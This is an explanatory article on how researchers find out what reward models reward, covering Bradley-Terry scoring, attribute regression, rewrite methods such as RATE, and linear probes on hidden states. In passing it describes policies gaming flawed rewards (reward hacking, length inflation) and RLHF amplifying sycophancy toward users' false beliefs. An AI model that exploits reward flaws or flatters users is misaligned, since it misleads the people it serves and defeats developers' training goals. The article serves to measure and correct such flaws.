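# Comparing attribute regression and internal concept probes in reward models

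## Reward models and two ways to find out what they reward

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score estimating how much people would like the response. AI developers fit reward models to human judgements and then use the scores to train chatbots, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They use learned scores for tone, helpfulness and the right amount of detail because no program can check these the way one can often check answers in mathematics or code.

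A developer who sees a reward model give one response 4.1 and another 2.7 cannot tell from the scores alone whether the higher-scoring response was more accurate, longer, or more agreeable to the user. Researchers have two main ways of finding out. In attribute regression, they measure properties of many responses, such as word count, without looking inside the model, and fit the scores as a weighted sum of those measurements. In the second method, they look for the same properties in the numbers the network computes on its way to the score, usually with a linear probe, which is a linear formula that predicts a property from those numbers. The two methods can give different answers about the same model because of how reward models work.

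### From preference pairs to scores

The training data are comparisons between responses. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Each ranking yields pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the training target is itself noisy.

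A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects scores to such pairs. If two responses to the same prompt have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

P(first preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose the scores are 2.0 and 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts an 82% chance that a person will pick the first response. Training then adjusts the network to reduce a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the person's choice. If the person picked the first response, the loss is 0.20 and the adjustment is small. If the person picked the second, the loss is 1.70, and the adjustment lowers the first score relative to the second.

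The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both leaves the prediction at 82%, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that the added constant can vary from prompt to prompt. An analyst who compares a recipe's score with that of some legal advice may therefore be comparing two arbitrary constants.

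The loss also does not account for why a person chose an answer. If people pick the more thorough answer, and thorough answers tend to be longer, a network that scores thoroughness and one that scores length will fit many of the same pairs, and adding more pairs of the same kind will not distinguish the two.

### Hidden states and the reward head

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. They replace the final layer, which turns the model's internal computations into a prediction of the next word, with a layer that outputs a single number.

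A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers called its hidden state. In an 8-billion-parameter model of the Llama family the list has 4,096 entries, and it passes through 32 layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step, which works on one token at a time. Both steps add their result to the hidden state. In a model that processes text from left to right, only the last token can draw on the entire prompt and response. The standard design, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lays it out, therefore computes the score from the last token's final hidden state h:

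r = w·h + b.

This last step is the reward head. The weight vector w has as many entries as h, and w·h is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. Subtracting one score from another cancels the constant b. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score measures how far h lies along it. Moving h at right angles to w doesn't change the score.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying reward models, organises every tool around w. The final hidden state is the sum of what the layers added, so the score splits into one term for each attention or feed-forward step, up to a final rescaling of the vector. An ordinary language model's output doesn't split as simply, because it is a distribution over tens of thousands of possible tokens. The split shows how much each step contributed to the score for one input. It does not show what the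 score would have been if an early step had produced a different output, because every later layer would then have worked from a different hidden state.

### How a flaw in the score reaches the policy

The policy is the language model that developers train with the scores. Given a prompt x, it produces each possible response y with some probability π(y|x). During training the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy π₀. If β is the strength of that penalty, the policy with the best trade-off is

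π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β).

Training multiplies the original probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, so a small error in the score can cause a large change in behaviour. If two answers are equally good and equally likely before training, but the longer one scores one point higher, then training with β = 0.5 makes the longer one e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the shorter (88% against 12%). With β = 0.1, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely.

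Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved a general version of this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. The paper is about sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, but the theorem covers any bounded measure of behaviour. Under the formula above, a behaviour becomes more frequent exactly when it covaries positively with the exponential factor across the starting policy's responses. If the training pressure is weak, this only requires that, for a given prompt, responses that show the behaviour score higher on average than those that do not. Under strong pressure, these averages can mislead because a few rare responses with extreme scores may reverse the direction of the change.

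A flawed score can also bias a model's responses without any training. In best-of-N sampling, a developer generates N responses to a prompt and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Suppose half of a policy's responses are long and every long one outscores every short one. The best of four will be long 94% of the time, because a short response is kept only if all four are short. Shapira and colleagues have a matching theorem for best-of-N sampling, in which N corresponds to training pressure.

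*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treats both routes as instances of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. When the flaw concerns length, responses grow longer without a matching improvement in quality. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) call this length inflation in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*.

### One concept, two methods, three claims

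Length makes a good test case because anyone can count words exactly, and because a preference for longer answers is sometimes justified. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical reward model whose score for a response comes 40% from helpfulness and 60% from length. Attribute regression and internal concept probes are both attempts to get this kind of breakdown, which would make such heavy reliance on length obvious.

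An analyst who uses regression collects a few thousand responses, records the score and word count of each, and estimates the difference in score associated with an extra hundred words. An analyst who works inside the model looks for a length direction, a vector v along which the hidden states of long responses differ from those of short ones. To find one, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, had a language model pad correct answers to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477, then subtracted the mean hidden state of the concise answers from that of the padded ones. The reward head is sensitive to v if w points in a similar or opposite direction, and insensitive if the two are at right angles.

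Either analyst might report that "the reward model has a length bias". That sentence can stand for three claims:

- The score varies with length: across some set of responses, longer ones get higher or lower scores.
- Length is encoded: a simple formula can recover it from the hidden state.
- Length is used: the score would change if the model's internal representation of length changed and the rest stayed the same.

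A small made-up model shows that a regression and a probe can both pick up length even when length has no effect on the score. Let the model's hidden state have two entries. The first is the response's length in hundreds of words, and the second is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. Let w = (0, 2) and b = 0, so that correct responses score 2 and incorrect ones 0 at any length. Suppose the model scores five responses of 300 words, four of them correct, and five of 100 words, one of them correct. The long responses average 1.6 and the short ones 0.4. A regression on length alone gives a slope of 0.6 points per extra hundred words, and a probe recovers length perfectly from the first entry.

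With weights w = (−0.6, 2), the opposite happens. The head now subtracts 0.6 points for every hundred words, but the long responses are correct so much more often that they and the short ones both average −0.2. The regression on length alone therefore finds no effect of length.

An analyst could repair both regressions by adding correctness as another attribute, but only if they had thought of it and could measure it. A deeper limit is that the slope depends on the ten responses as well as the reward model. With ten different responses, in which short answers were correct as often as long ones, the slope would change even though the network had not. Lamparth and colleagues therefore define how strongly a reward relies on a feature relative to an audit distribution, which is the set of prompts and responses on which someone examines the model.

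The plain correlation still matters, because the theorem of Shapira and colleagues depends only on whether a behaviour and the score are correlated in the policy's own responses. With w = (0, 2), training would still lengthen a policy's answers if its longer answers were more often correct. The added length would then be a side effect of added accuracy, and a developer who saw the correlation and subtracted a length penalty would penalise correct answers.

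In a real network no entry carries the label "length". The direction v is an estimate, and it may have picked up detail, tone or formatting along with word count. Researchers therefore intervene on the hidden state and watch what happens to the score. There are two basic interventions:

- Steering replaces h with h + αv, where the number α sets the size and sign of the push.
- Ablation replaces h with h − (v·h)v, where v has length one, which removes the part of h that lies along v.

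In the made-up model, ablation with v = (1, 0) sets the length entry to zero. This changes no scores if w = (0, 2), but if w = (−0.6, 2), it raises the score of a 300-word response by 1.8 points and that of a 100-word response by 0.6. Researchers can always calculate the effect from w in this way when they ablate at the final hidden state. They can also intervene at an earlier layer, but the remaining layers then process the altered state, so they have to run the network to learn the result.

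### The models that recur

Most of the experiments use a few reward models whose weights anyone can download. The Skywork models, from Skywork AI, follow the plain design described above. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first generation. The team replaced the final layer of two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-27B, with a randomly initialised reward head and trained them on about 80,000 preference pairs. None of the seven other loss functions they tried beat the Bradley-Terry loss on average. Models labelled "v0.2" were trained on a second version of the data, from which the team had removed about 5,000 pairs whose prompts overlapped with RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduced the second generation, eight models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters trained on 26 million pairs, still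 with the Bradley-Terry loss alone.

Wang and colleagues built ArmoRM differently from the plain design. They froze an 8-billion-parameter network and fitted a linear layer that predicts 19 labelled objectives, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, from the final hidden state. These 19 outputs are linear probes, except that the score depends on them by construction. A small gating network weights the objectives according to the prompt, so safety can count for more when a request looks dangerous. Most of the objectives correlated strongly with verbosity, so the team subtracted a multiple of the verbosity output from each to cancel the correlation on a reference dataset. For any one prompt, the score is still a linear function of h, but the vector w changes from prompt to prompt. Nadaf uses the average of the 19 directions as a stand-in for w.

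The oldest model is OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023). It is much smaller than the others and is built on DeBERTa, a network that analyses text but does not generate it. Its training data combine human comparisons of summaries, web-based answers and chatbot replies with synthetic responses. On held-out pairs, it picks the preferred response 62% to 71% of the time for the human data and 99.9% for the synthetic data. OpenAssistant suspects that some surface pattern gives the synthetic answers away. Fein and colleagues tested this model and four recent ones for length bias. It gave verbose answers higher scores, while several of the newer models gave them lower scores.

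## Regressing reward scores on attributes, and rewriting responses

Anyone who can obtain a reward model's scores can study what raises and lowers them, even without access to its weights. Attribute regression estimates how scores vary with the attributes of unedited responses. In a controlled rewrite, the analyst edits a response to change one attribute and scores it again. Rewrites give stronger evidence about causes, but regression takes less work and covers many attributes at once.

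### Building the regression

The analyst first chooses attributes and a way to measure each. A program can compute some of them. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, count characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and markers for bold text, and compute the share of a response's tokens that also occur in the prompt. For attributes that require reading the response, such as hedging or flattery, researchers usually use a judge model, which is a language model instructed to rate a response or to pick which of two responses shows the attribute more. Judge models make mistakes, but they come closer to measuring the intended attribute, which an exact count can miss.

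Suppose the analyst has scored five responses to each of a thousand prompts and wants to know about length, lists and hedging. For response j to prompt i, the regression is

rᵢⱼ = aᵢ + β₁·lengthᵢⱼ + β₂·listsᵢⱼ + β₃·hedgingᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ.

The term aᵢ is a separate constant for each prompt. It absorbs everything that the responses to one prompt have in common, including the arbitrary constant that Bradley-Terry training leaves in the scores. Fitting it is equivalent to subtracting the prompt's average from every score and every measurement. Skipping this step can produce a false length effect. For example, if a reward model scores all answers to coding questions five points above all small talk, and coding answers are longer, then length and score will correlate across the dataset even if the longer of two answers to the same question never scores higher.

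Word counts run into the hundreds while list counts rarely pass three, so the raw coefficients are hard to compare. The analyst therefore divides each attribute by the standard deviation of its differences from the prompt average. A coefficient of 0.4 on length then means a response one standard deviation longer scores 0.4 points higher, if lists and hedging are equal. To compare several reward models, the analyst must also rescale the scores, since one model's scores may span ten points and another's a tenth of a point.

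Least squares finds the coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared errors eᵢⱼ. The variance explained, R², is the share of the variation in scores within prompts that the attributes account for. A regression can have very precise coefficients and a low R², which means that the attributes do matter but most of the variation depends on something the analyst didn't measure.

### Length and score in recent reward models

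Fein and colleagues computed rank correlations between length and score on RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench. The correlation was 0.61 for the old DeBERTa model and 0.27 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model of the second Skywork generation. These figures pool responses to different prompts. The team also computed the correlation separately for each of 512 prompts, using 64 candidate answers per prompt. Averaged over five reward models and ignoring sign, it was only 0.10. Pooling may not explain the whole drop, because the prompts and answers also differed.

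*PIKA* (2025), which introduced a synthetic training dataset, reports a similar pooled correlation of 0.31 over 5,000 prompts with five responses each. The chosen responses were 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, and the longest of the five was chosen for 30.8% of prompts. The paper concludes that length is not the dominant factor, which seems right, although random selection would pick the longest response only 20% of the time.

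Another way to look for a length effect is to compare a model's accuracy when the better response is longer with its accuracy when the better response is shorter. Shinoda and colleagues did this on RewardBench for FsfairX, an openly available reward model from 2024, and found accuracies of 95.1% and 77.9%. The gap has more to do with FsfairX than with the difficulty of the pairs, since GRM, a smaller model, scored 89.9% and 89.3% on the same two groups. It is less clear that length itself is responsible, because the accuracy of FsfairX also fell by 18 points when the better response had fewer paragraphs and by 20 when it had fewer exclamation marks, and longer responses usually contain more of both.

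### A coefficient describes a model and a dataset together

Lamparth and colleagues give the regression coefficients a formal definition, which they call linear reliance. Let Φ be the vector of measured attributes φ₁, …, φ_K of a response, R̃ the reward model's score, and μ the audit distribution. The linear reliance of the score on the attributes is

g(R̃; μ) = (E_μ[ΦΦᵀ])⁻¹ E_μ[Φ R̃],

where E_μ denotes the average over the audit distribution. The last factor holds the average product of each attribute with the score. The matrix ΦΦᵀ holds the products of the attributes with one another, and multiplying by its inverse corrects for their overlap. The inverse exists only if no attribute is an exact combination of the others. The result is the vector of least-squares coefficients that an analyst would get with unlimited data. It splits the score into a weighted sum of attributes, Σ gᵢφᵢ, and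 a remainder whose average product with every attribute is zero. The definition has no prompt constants, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt can change g. Lamparth and colleagues also provide a centred version that such shifts leave alone.

By definition, g depends on the score, the list of attributes and the distribution. If the score were a weighted sum of the measured attributes, g would recover the same weights on any dataset. Reward models are more complicated than that, so the weights can vary with the dataset. Suppose a model's score rises by one point per hundred words up to 400 words and falls at the same rate beyond that. On responses spread evenly between 100 and 400 words, the slope is +1. Between 400 and 700 words it is −1, and over the whole range it is zero. Each slope is correct for its own dataset, but the model has no single length coefficient. Lamparth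 and colleagues base their theorem about failed bias corrections on this dependence, because training moves a policy away from the responses used to estimate g.

### What people reward

A reward model that favours long answers may accurately reflect its raters' preferences. One can check by running the same regression on human ratings. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) did this in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Participants wrote opening prompts, received answers from up to four chatbots, and rated each answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 answers from 21 chatbots, rated by 1,396 people.

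Their regression has a constant for each conversation, as in the specification above, plus terms for which chatbot wrote the answer and where it appeared on the screen. Twelve features of the text come on top. Length, measured as the logarithm of the word count, had the largest coefficient:

| Feature of the answer | Rating points per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
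| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Caution phrases | +0.05 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 |

The chatbot's identity and the screen position alone explained 19.5% of the variance within conversations, and adding all twelve features raised this to 25.6%. The regression therefore did not capture most of what made people prefer one answer to another. In later turns, where participants compared two answers from the same chatbot, length still had a positive coefficient, but it was smaller (1.84).

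These results suggest that a reward model with a positive length coefficient may be behaving as it was trained to. But they don't justify rewarding length without limit. The median answer in PRISM was 57 words long, and a preference for 80 words over 50 is little evidence of a preference for 800 over 500.

Some features also fail to measure what their names suggest. Chen and colleagues designed seven of the twelve as proxies for attributes whose importance participants had rated, then compared them with participants' impressions of the answers they chose. Caution phrases had almost no association with how safe participants found an answer. The density of numbers and capitalised words, the proxy for factual content, had almost no association with how factual an answer seemed, and length predicted perceived factuality better. The near-zero coefficient on caution phrases is therefore not evidence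 that people are indifferent to safety.

Earlier regressions of this sort usually began with a suspicion. Sharma and colleagues, for example, investigated sycophancy in 2023 and found that people tend to prefer responses that agree with them. An analyst who works this way can only find effects that someone thought to look for. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, let an algorithm propose the attributes. They took pairs of responses and computed the difference between their text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a text's content. A sparse autoencoder then learned to rebuild each difference from a few of 32 features, and a language model described each feature in words. Finally, a logistic regression estimated how each feature changes the chance that a person prefers the first response:

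P(first preferred) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ).

Here z is the feature's value for the pair and ℓ is the difference in word count, which the team included to control for length. On LMArena, a website where visitors vote on chatbot answers, refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 percentage points and Markdown formatting raised it by 19. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered the win rate by 14 points compared with refusing. The effects of several features changed sign between datasets. Flippant jokes helped on Reddit and LMArena but hurt in HH-RLHF. LMArena's voters liked an informal tone, but it was the most disliked feature in PRISM.

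Movva and colleagues caution that their features correlate with people's choices but may not cause them. A reward model can learn the correlation either way, as one of their experiments shows. A reward model trained on LMArena votes answered only 8.9% of RewardBench 2's safety questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. When the team reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model, its safety accuracy rose to 46.2% and its performance elsewhere barely changed.

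### What distorts the coefficients

The most familiar problem is a missing measure of quality. If better answers are also longer, a regression without quality gives length some of the credit:

slope on length = effect of length + (effect of quality × gain in quality per unit of length).

This explains the slope of 0.6 in the previous section's made-up model. Length had no effect of its own, but correct answers scored two points more, and the share of correct answers rose by 0.3 per extra hundred words, which gives 0 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Movva and colleagues removed mathematics and coding questions from their data partly because correctness may dominate people's choices on those questions and text embeddings are unlikely to capture it.

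Measuring quality helps only as far as the measurement is reliable. Reliability is the share of a measurement's variance that reflects the real attribute and not random error. Random error in measuring an attribute multiplies its slope by the reliability, so at a reliability of 0.6, a true slope of 0.5 appears as 0.3. If the analyst standardises the attribute by the spread of the noisy ratings, the slope is multiplied by the square root of the reliability instead and appears as 0.39. Random error in the ratings or scores that the regression predicts is less harmful, because it widens the margins of error without biasing the slopes.

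Comparing responses within a prompt makes noise a larger share of the variation in ratings. Suppose a judge's helpfulness ratings have a reliability of 0.8 across a dataset, but half of the real variation in helpfulness is between prompts. Subtracting each prompt's average rating removes that half but leaves the judge's errors, so the reliability falls to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or about 0.67.

When an attribute is measured with noise, a regression can credit part of its effect to a correlated attribute that is measured well. Suppose a reward model gives one point per standard deviation of quality and nothing for length, and quality and length have a correlation of 0.5. If a judge measures quality with a reliability of 0.6 and a program counts words exactly, the regression assigns 0.24 points to each standard deviation of length. The analyst finds a length bias that doesn't exist, even after controlling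 for quality. Regressions on reward models are prone to this error because word counts are exact and almost every other attribute depends on a judge.

Even when attributes are measured perfectly, their effects are hard to separate if the attributes are correlated. If length and detail have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of each coefficient is about 2.3 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. The data may show that long, detailed answers score higher without showing how much of the difference is due to length. Adding more responses of the same kind reduces this uncertainty slowly, and adding a few that are short but detailed, or long but empty, reduces it much faster.

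Adding the wrong attribute to the regression also distorts its estimates. Suppose that including a worked example raises a response's score by 0.5 points, and that 0.3 of this comes from making the response longer. A regression that controls for length gives the example a coefficient of 0.2. This correctly measures what an example adds at a fixed length, but someone deciding whether to include examples would want the total effect of 0.5. Overall helpfulness ratings are a particularly bad control, because clarity, accuracy and relevance all affect the score through helpfulness. Lamparth and colleagues make a related point about length, which reflects the influence of several other properties and is sometimes informative about quality. No purely statistical test can determine which attributes belong in the regression, so the analyst has to decide what counts as part of the effect.

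Finally, an average can hide opposite effects. A reward model might add half a point for length when the prompt asks for an essay and subtract half a point when it asks for a date. With equal numbers of each prompt, the length coefficient is zero. In the human ratings, Chen and colleagues found that the length coefficient grew by 1.38 points with each standard deviation of prompt length and was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics. Agreement with the user is a harder case because whether it is desirable depends on whether the user is right. Fein and colleagues tested right and wrong suggestions separately, on questions that five reward models could answer correctly unaided. The models favored the user's suggestion 24% to 63% of the time when it was wrong and 60% to nearly 100% of the time when it was right. A single coefficient on agreement would blend the two cases.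 An analyst can separate them by letting the coefficient vary with the type of prompt, if they know which types matter.

### Rewriting responses

A controlled rewrite avoids many of these problems, because the two versions share their topic, their facts and most of their wording. It can also give the opposite result to a regression. For example, the larger Skywork model's scores correlated positively with length on RewardBench 2, but the model tended to give correct answers to mathematics problems lower scores when Fein and colleagues padded them.

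Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, used rewrites to explain a reward model's individual choices. They started with a pair of responses and 15 attributes, including clarity, correctness, harmlessness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o identified the relevant words in the responses, then made edits centred on them to make the winning response worse or the losing one better. They called an edit a counterfactual if it reversed the reward model's preference and a "semifactual" if it did not. The share of pairs in which editing an attribute reverses the preference measures how sensitive the model is to that attribute.

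In at least one case, the results were consistent with a known difference in training data. Jiang and colleagues compared two versions of OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model, only the later of which had trained on data about harmful requests. On such requests, the later version was most sensitive to harmlessness and related attributes, and the rank correlation between the two versions' orderings of the 15 attributes was only 0.16, compared with 0.71 on a general dataset. The edits also exposed some odd behaviour. In an example about betting on dog fights, the later version gave a refusal a higher score after an edit made it disrespectful to the user.

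A drawback of counting reversals is that the result depends on how close the paired responses' scores were before the edit. An edit that lowers a response's score by one point reverses the preference if that response led by half a point, but not if it led by three. Jiang and colleagues note that their sensitivities reflect the dataset as well as the model. Measuring the change in score avoids this dependence, but then any side effect of the edit directly affects the result.

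### Why RATE rewrites twice

Language models rarely change only what someone asked them to change. GPT-4o, for instance, almost always corrects typos when it rewrites a text. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) show the consequences by testing whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect its score. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. The reward model FsfairX gave one of these reviews −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with the rewrite would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points.

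Reber and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the first rewrite to start with a vowel again. This second rewrite also scored −5.6. Both rewrites have clean spelling but different opening letters, so comparing their scores gives the correct effect, zero.

In general, let Re(y, 1) be the response y rewritten to have the attribute, Re(y, 0) the response rewritten to lack it, and R the reward model's score. RATE computes a difference δ for each response:

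- If y has the attribute, δ = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)).
- If y lacks it, δ = R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

The average of δ over the dataset estimates the average treatment effect, which is how much the score would change if the attribute changed and everything else stayed the same. The formula does not use the original response's score. An analyst can also average over only the responses that had the attribute, or only those that lacked it. The two results may differ, because removing the attribute from a good answer can lower the score more than adding it to a poor one would raise it.

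Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased under two assumptions. The unwanted changes must follow the same distribution in both directions of rewriting, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of everything else. Both terms of δ then contain the same expected side effect, which the subtraction removes. Typo correction fits these assumptions well, but changing length may not. If GPT-4o adds headings when it lengthens an answer and removes them when it shortens one, the effect of headings stays in the estimate.

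The team tested RATE in settings where they roughly knew the true answer. As they increased the share of misspelled words in the reviews starting with a vowel, the plain comparison of averages and the single rewrite both fell further below zero, while RATE stayed close to zero. They then treated a sentiment classifier as a reward model, since a review's length should hardly affect its output, and drew samples of film reviews in which length and positive sentiment ranged from unrelated to perfectly matched. The plain comparison changed greatly with the sample and the single rewrite became increasingly negative, but RATE again stayed near zero. A third test used ArmoRM and helpfulness, an attribute that should raise the score. As the team made helpful answers more complex, the plain comparison's estimate grew, while RATE's remained nearly constant.

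On existing reward models, RATE gave much smaller effects than the plain comparison for length, complexity and helpfulness, and larger ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that length bias may be mainly an artefact of comparing averages. They also examined a model that NCSOFT built to correct the biases of FsfairX. Its improvement on length looked smaller under RATE than under the plain comparison, and the correction may have introduced a penalty for complexity.

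This conclusion can be reconciled with the 17-point accuracy gap that Shinoda and colleagues found for FsfairX, because the two results concern different kinds of long answers. GPT-4o was instructed to make answers longer and change nothing else, which is close to padding. The long responses in RewardBench also have more paragraphs, more exclamation marks and perhaps more content. Those features could affect FsfairX's scores even if extra words alone have little effect. Together, the findings suggest a bias towards a style of answer that combines length with other features, but neither experiment tested that directly.

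RATE also depends on the attribute making sense for the text. When GPT-4o was asked to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, it eventually produced a question about folding them so that they are "annoyingly the same size". The team reads samples of the rewrites to catch such failures and acknowledges that judging their quality is subjective.

### Adding and removing a behaviour

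RATE and contrastive explanations both start from a list of attributes. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to suggest them. Given a prompt, two responses and the reward model's preference between them, this explainer writes short descriptions of what the preferred response does differently, such as "Restates the original equation before solving it."

A rewriting model is then used to test each description by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. Requiring both results gives some protection against side effects of rewriting. If the rewriter improves every text it edits, additions will tend to pass but removals will fail. However, a rewriter that improves texts when adding a behaviour and damages them when removing it would pass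 both tests for any behaviour.

He and colleagues first trained the explainer to imitate GPT-4o's explanations. They then trained it further to favour descriptions that had passed both tests over those that had not. On 300 new pairs with three descriptions each, the best version for each reward model outperformed both GPT-4o and the fixed attribute list of Jiang and colleagues:

| Reward model | Fixed attribute list | GPT-4o | RewardExplainer |
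|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21% | 36% | 48% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1.7 billion parameters | 23% | 35% | 41% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19% | 38% | 45% |

The percentages are the shares of descriptions that passed both tests. If every edit moved the score up or down at random, a quarter would pass. Training on the reward model's reactions therefore helps, but more than half of the resulting descriptions still fail, including many that presumably sound convincing. Almost two-thirds of GPT-4o's descriptions failed, and nobody had checked those against the reward model beforehand.

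Passing also depends on clean edits. To keep the edits small, He and colleagues have a language model find the passages that show the behaviour before the rewriter changes anything. A judge model rated these edits on a scale from 1 to 10, giving additions an average of 9.6 and removals an average of 9.3. Without the search for passages, removals averaged 8.0.

One of their examples shows that a highly rated edit can still change more than the intended behaviour. The prompt asks why cattle can fly, and the behaviour being tested is answering directly before giving context. The lower-scoring response rambles about cattle having "wings or the ability to fly" while not being capable of flight. The rewriter put "No—cattle cannot fly" in front of it, and the score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. But this sentence also supplies a clear, correct answer that the response had lacked, so the 2.7-point gain mixes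 directness with correctness. In the higher-scoring response, the rewriter kept the correct answer but moved it after the explanation, and the score fell from 7.1 to 5.8. This 1.3-point drop is a better estimate of the effect of directness.

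## Reading concepts from a reward model's hidden states

An analyst who has a reward model's weights as well as its scores can look for a concept in the hidden states, usually with a linear probe. The analyst collects examples with and without the concept, chooses where in the network to read the hidden states, fits the probe on some of the examples, and tests it on the rest.

### From examples to a probe

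The examples determine what a probe can find. An analyst can collect responses that people have already rated, which are varied but carry whatever correlations the data contain, or write matched pairs. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) used matched pairs to study reward hacking, in which a policy earns high rewards by exploiting flaws in the reward. For each of three concepts, including deception, the team wrote 80 pairs of sentences that differed in the concept but had similar length, structure and phrasing. They avoided programming examples so that the directions would not depend on coding vocabulary. They used 60 pairs to find each direction and 20 to check it. The networks studied were policies, but the same method applies to a reward model.

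The analyst must also choose which token's hidden state to read. The last token is the natural choice in a reward model, since the reward head takes its hidden state as input. But a concept confined to one phrase, such as a compliment in the opening sentence, may be easier to detect at the tokens of that phrase.

*From Rebound to Remedy* reads concepts from layers 60% to 75% of the way through the network, or roughly layers 19 to 24 of a 32-layer model. Reading the final hidden state instead lets the analyst compare the concept direction with the reward head's weight vector w. That comparison makes little sense at layer 20, because twelve more layers transform the hidden state before it reaches the head. An analyst who tries every layer and keeps the best should choose it on one set of examples and report results on another, because the best of 32 noisy results is usually inflated by chance.

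A common measure of a probe's success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen example with the concept higher than a randomly chosen example without it. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair the wrong way round. The test examples should come from new prompts, because otherwise a probe can do well by detecting the topics of the prompts it was fitted on.

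A linear probe may also miss a concept that the network represents in a more complicated way. Fein and colleagues found that a single direction captured much of the bias related to length, uncertainty and position, but sycophancy and a preference for the style of particular language models were harder to capture this way.

### Two formulas for a concept direction

The simplest concept direction is the difference in means. If h⁺ stands for the hidden states of the n₊ examples with the concept, and h⁻ for those of the n₋ examples without it, then

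d = (1/n₊) Σ h⁺ − (1/n₋) Σ h⁻.

A probe instead consists of a vector u and a constant k such that u·h + k predicts the label y, which is 1 for examples with the concept and 0 for the rest. A least-squares probe minimises

Σ (yᵢ − u·hᵢ − k)².

A logistic probe turns its output into a probability, pᵢ = σ(u·hᵢ + k), and minimises

−Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)].

The least-squares solution points along S⁻¹d, where S is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. Multiplying by S⁻¹ corrects for correlations between parts of the hidden state, much as the inverse matrix in linear reliance corrects for overlapping attributes. The logistic solution points the same way if both groups of hidden states follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix.

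This correction matters when concepts are correlated. Suppose a hidden state has two entries and moves by (1, 0) when a response is long and by (0.6, 0.8) when it is detailed. In the analyst's data, 80% of the long responses are detailed but only 20% of the short ones are. The difference in means for length is then

(1, 0) + 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.36, 0.48),

which mixes length with detail. The least-squares probe is u = (1, −0.75). Its output rises by 1 when a response is long. When a response is detailed, the output changes by 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.

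The probe therefore measures length without interference from detail. But u is not (1, 0), the direction in which length moves the hidden state, because it tilts away from that direction to cancel the effect of detail. The analyst can recover (1, 0) by balancing the data so that long and short responses are detailed equally often. The difference in means is then exactly (1, 0), while the probe remains (1, −0.75). This is a good reason to use matched pairs, although d also includes any side effects of writing or editing them.

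The correction is only partial with real networks. The covariance matrix of a hidden state with 4,096 entries has more than eight million distinct values, and a few hundred examples cannot determine them. Analysts therefore penalise large weights. For least squares, this means replacing S with S + λI, where I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. As λ grows, the probe's direction approaches the difference in means.

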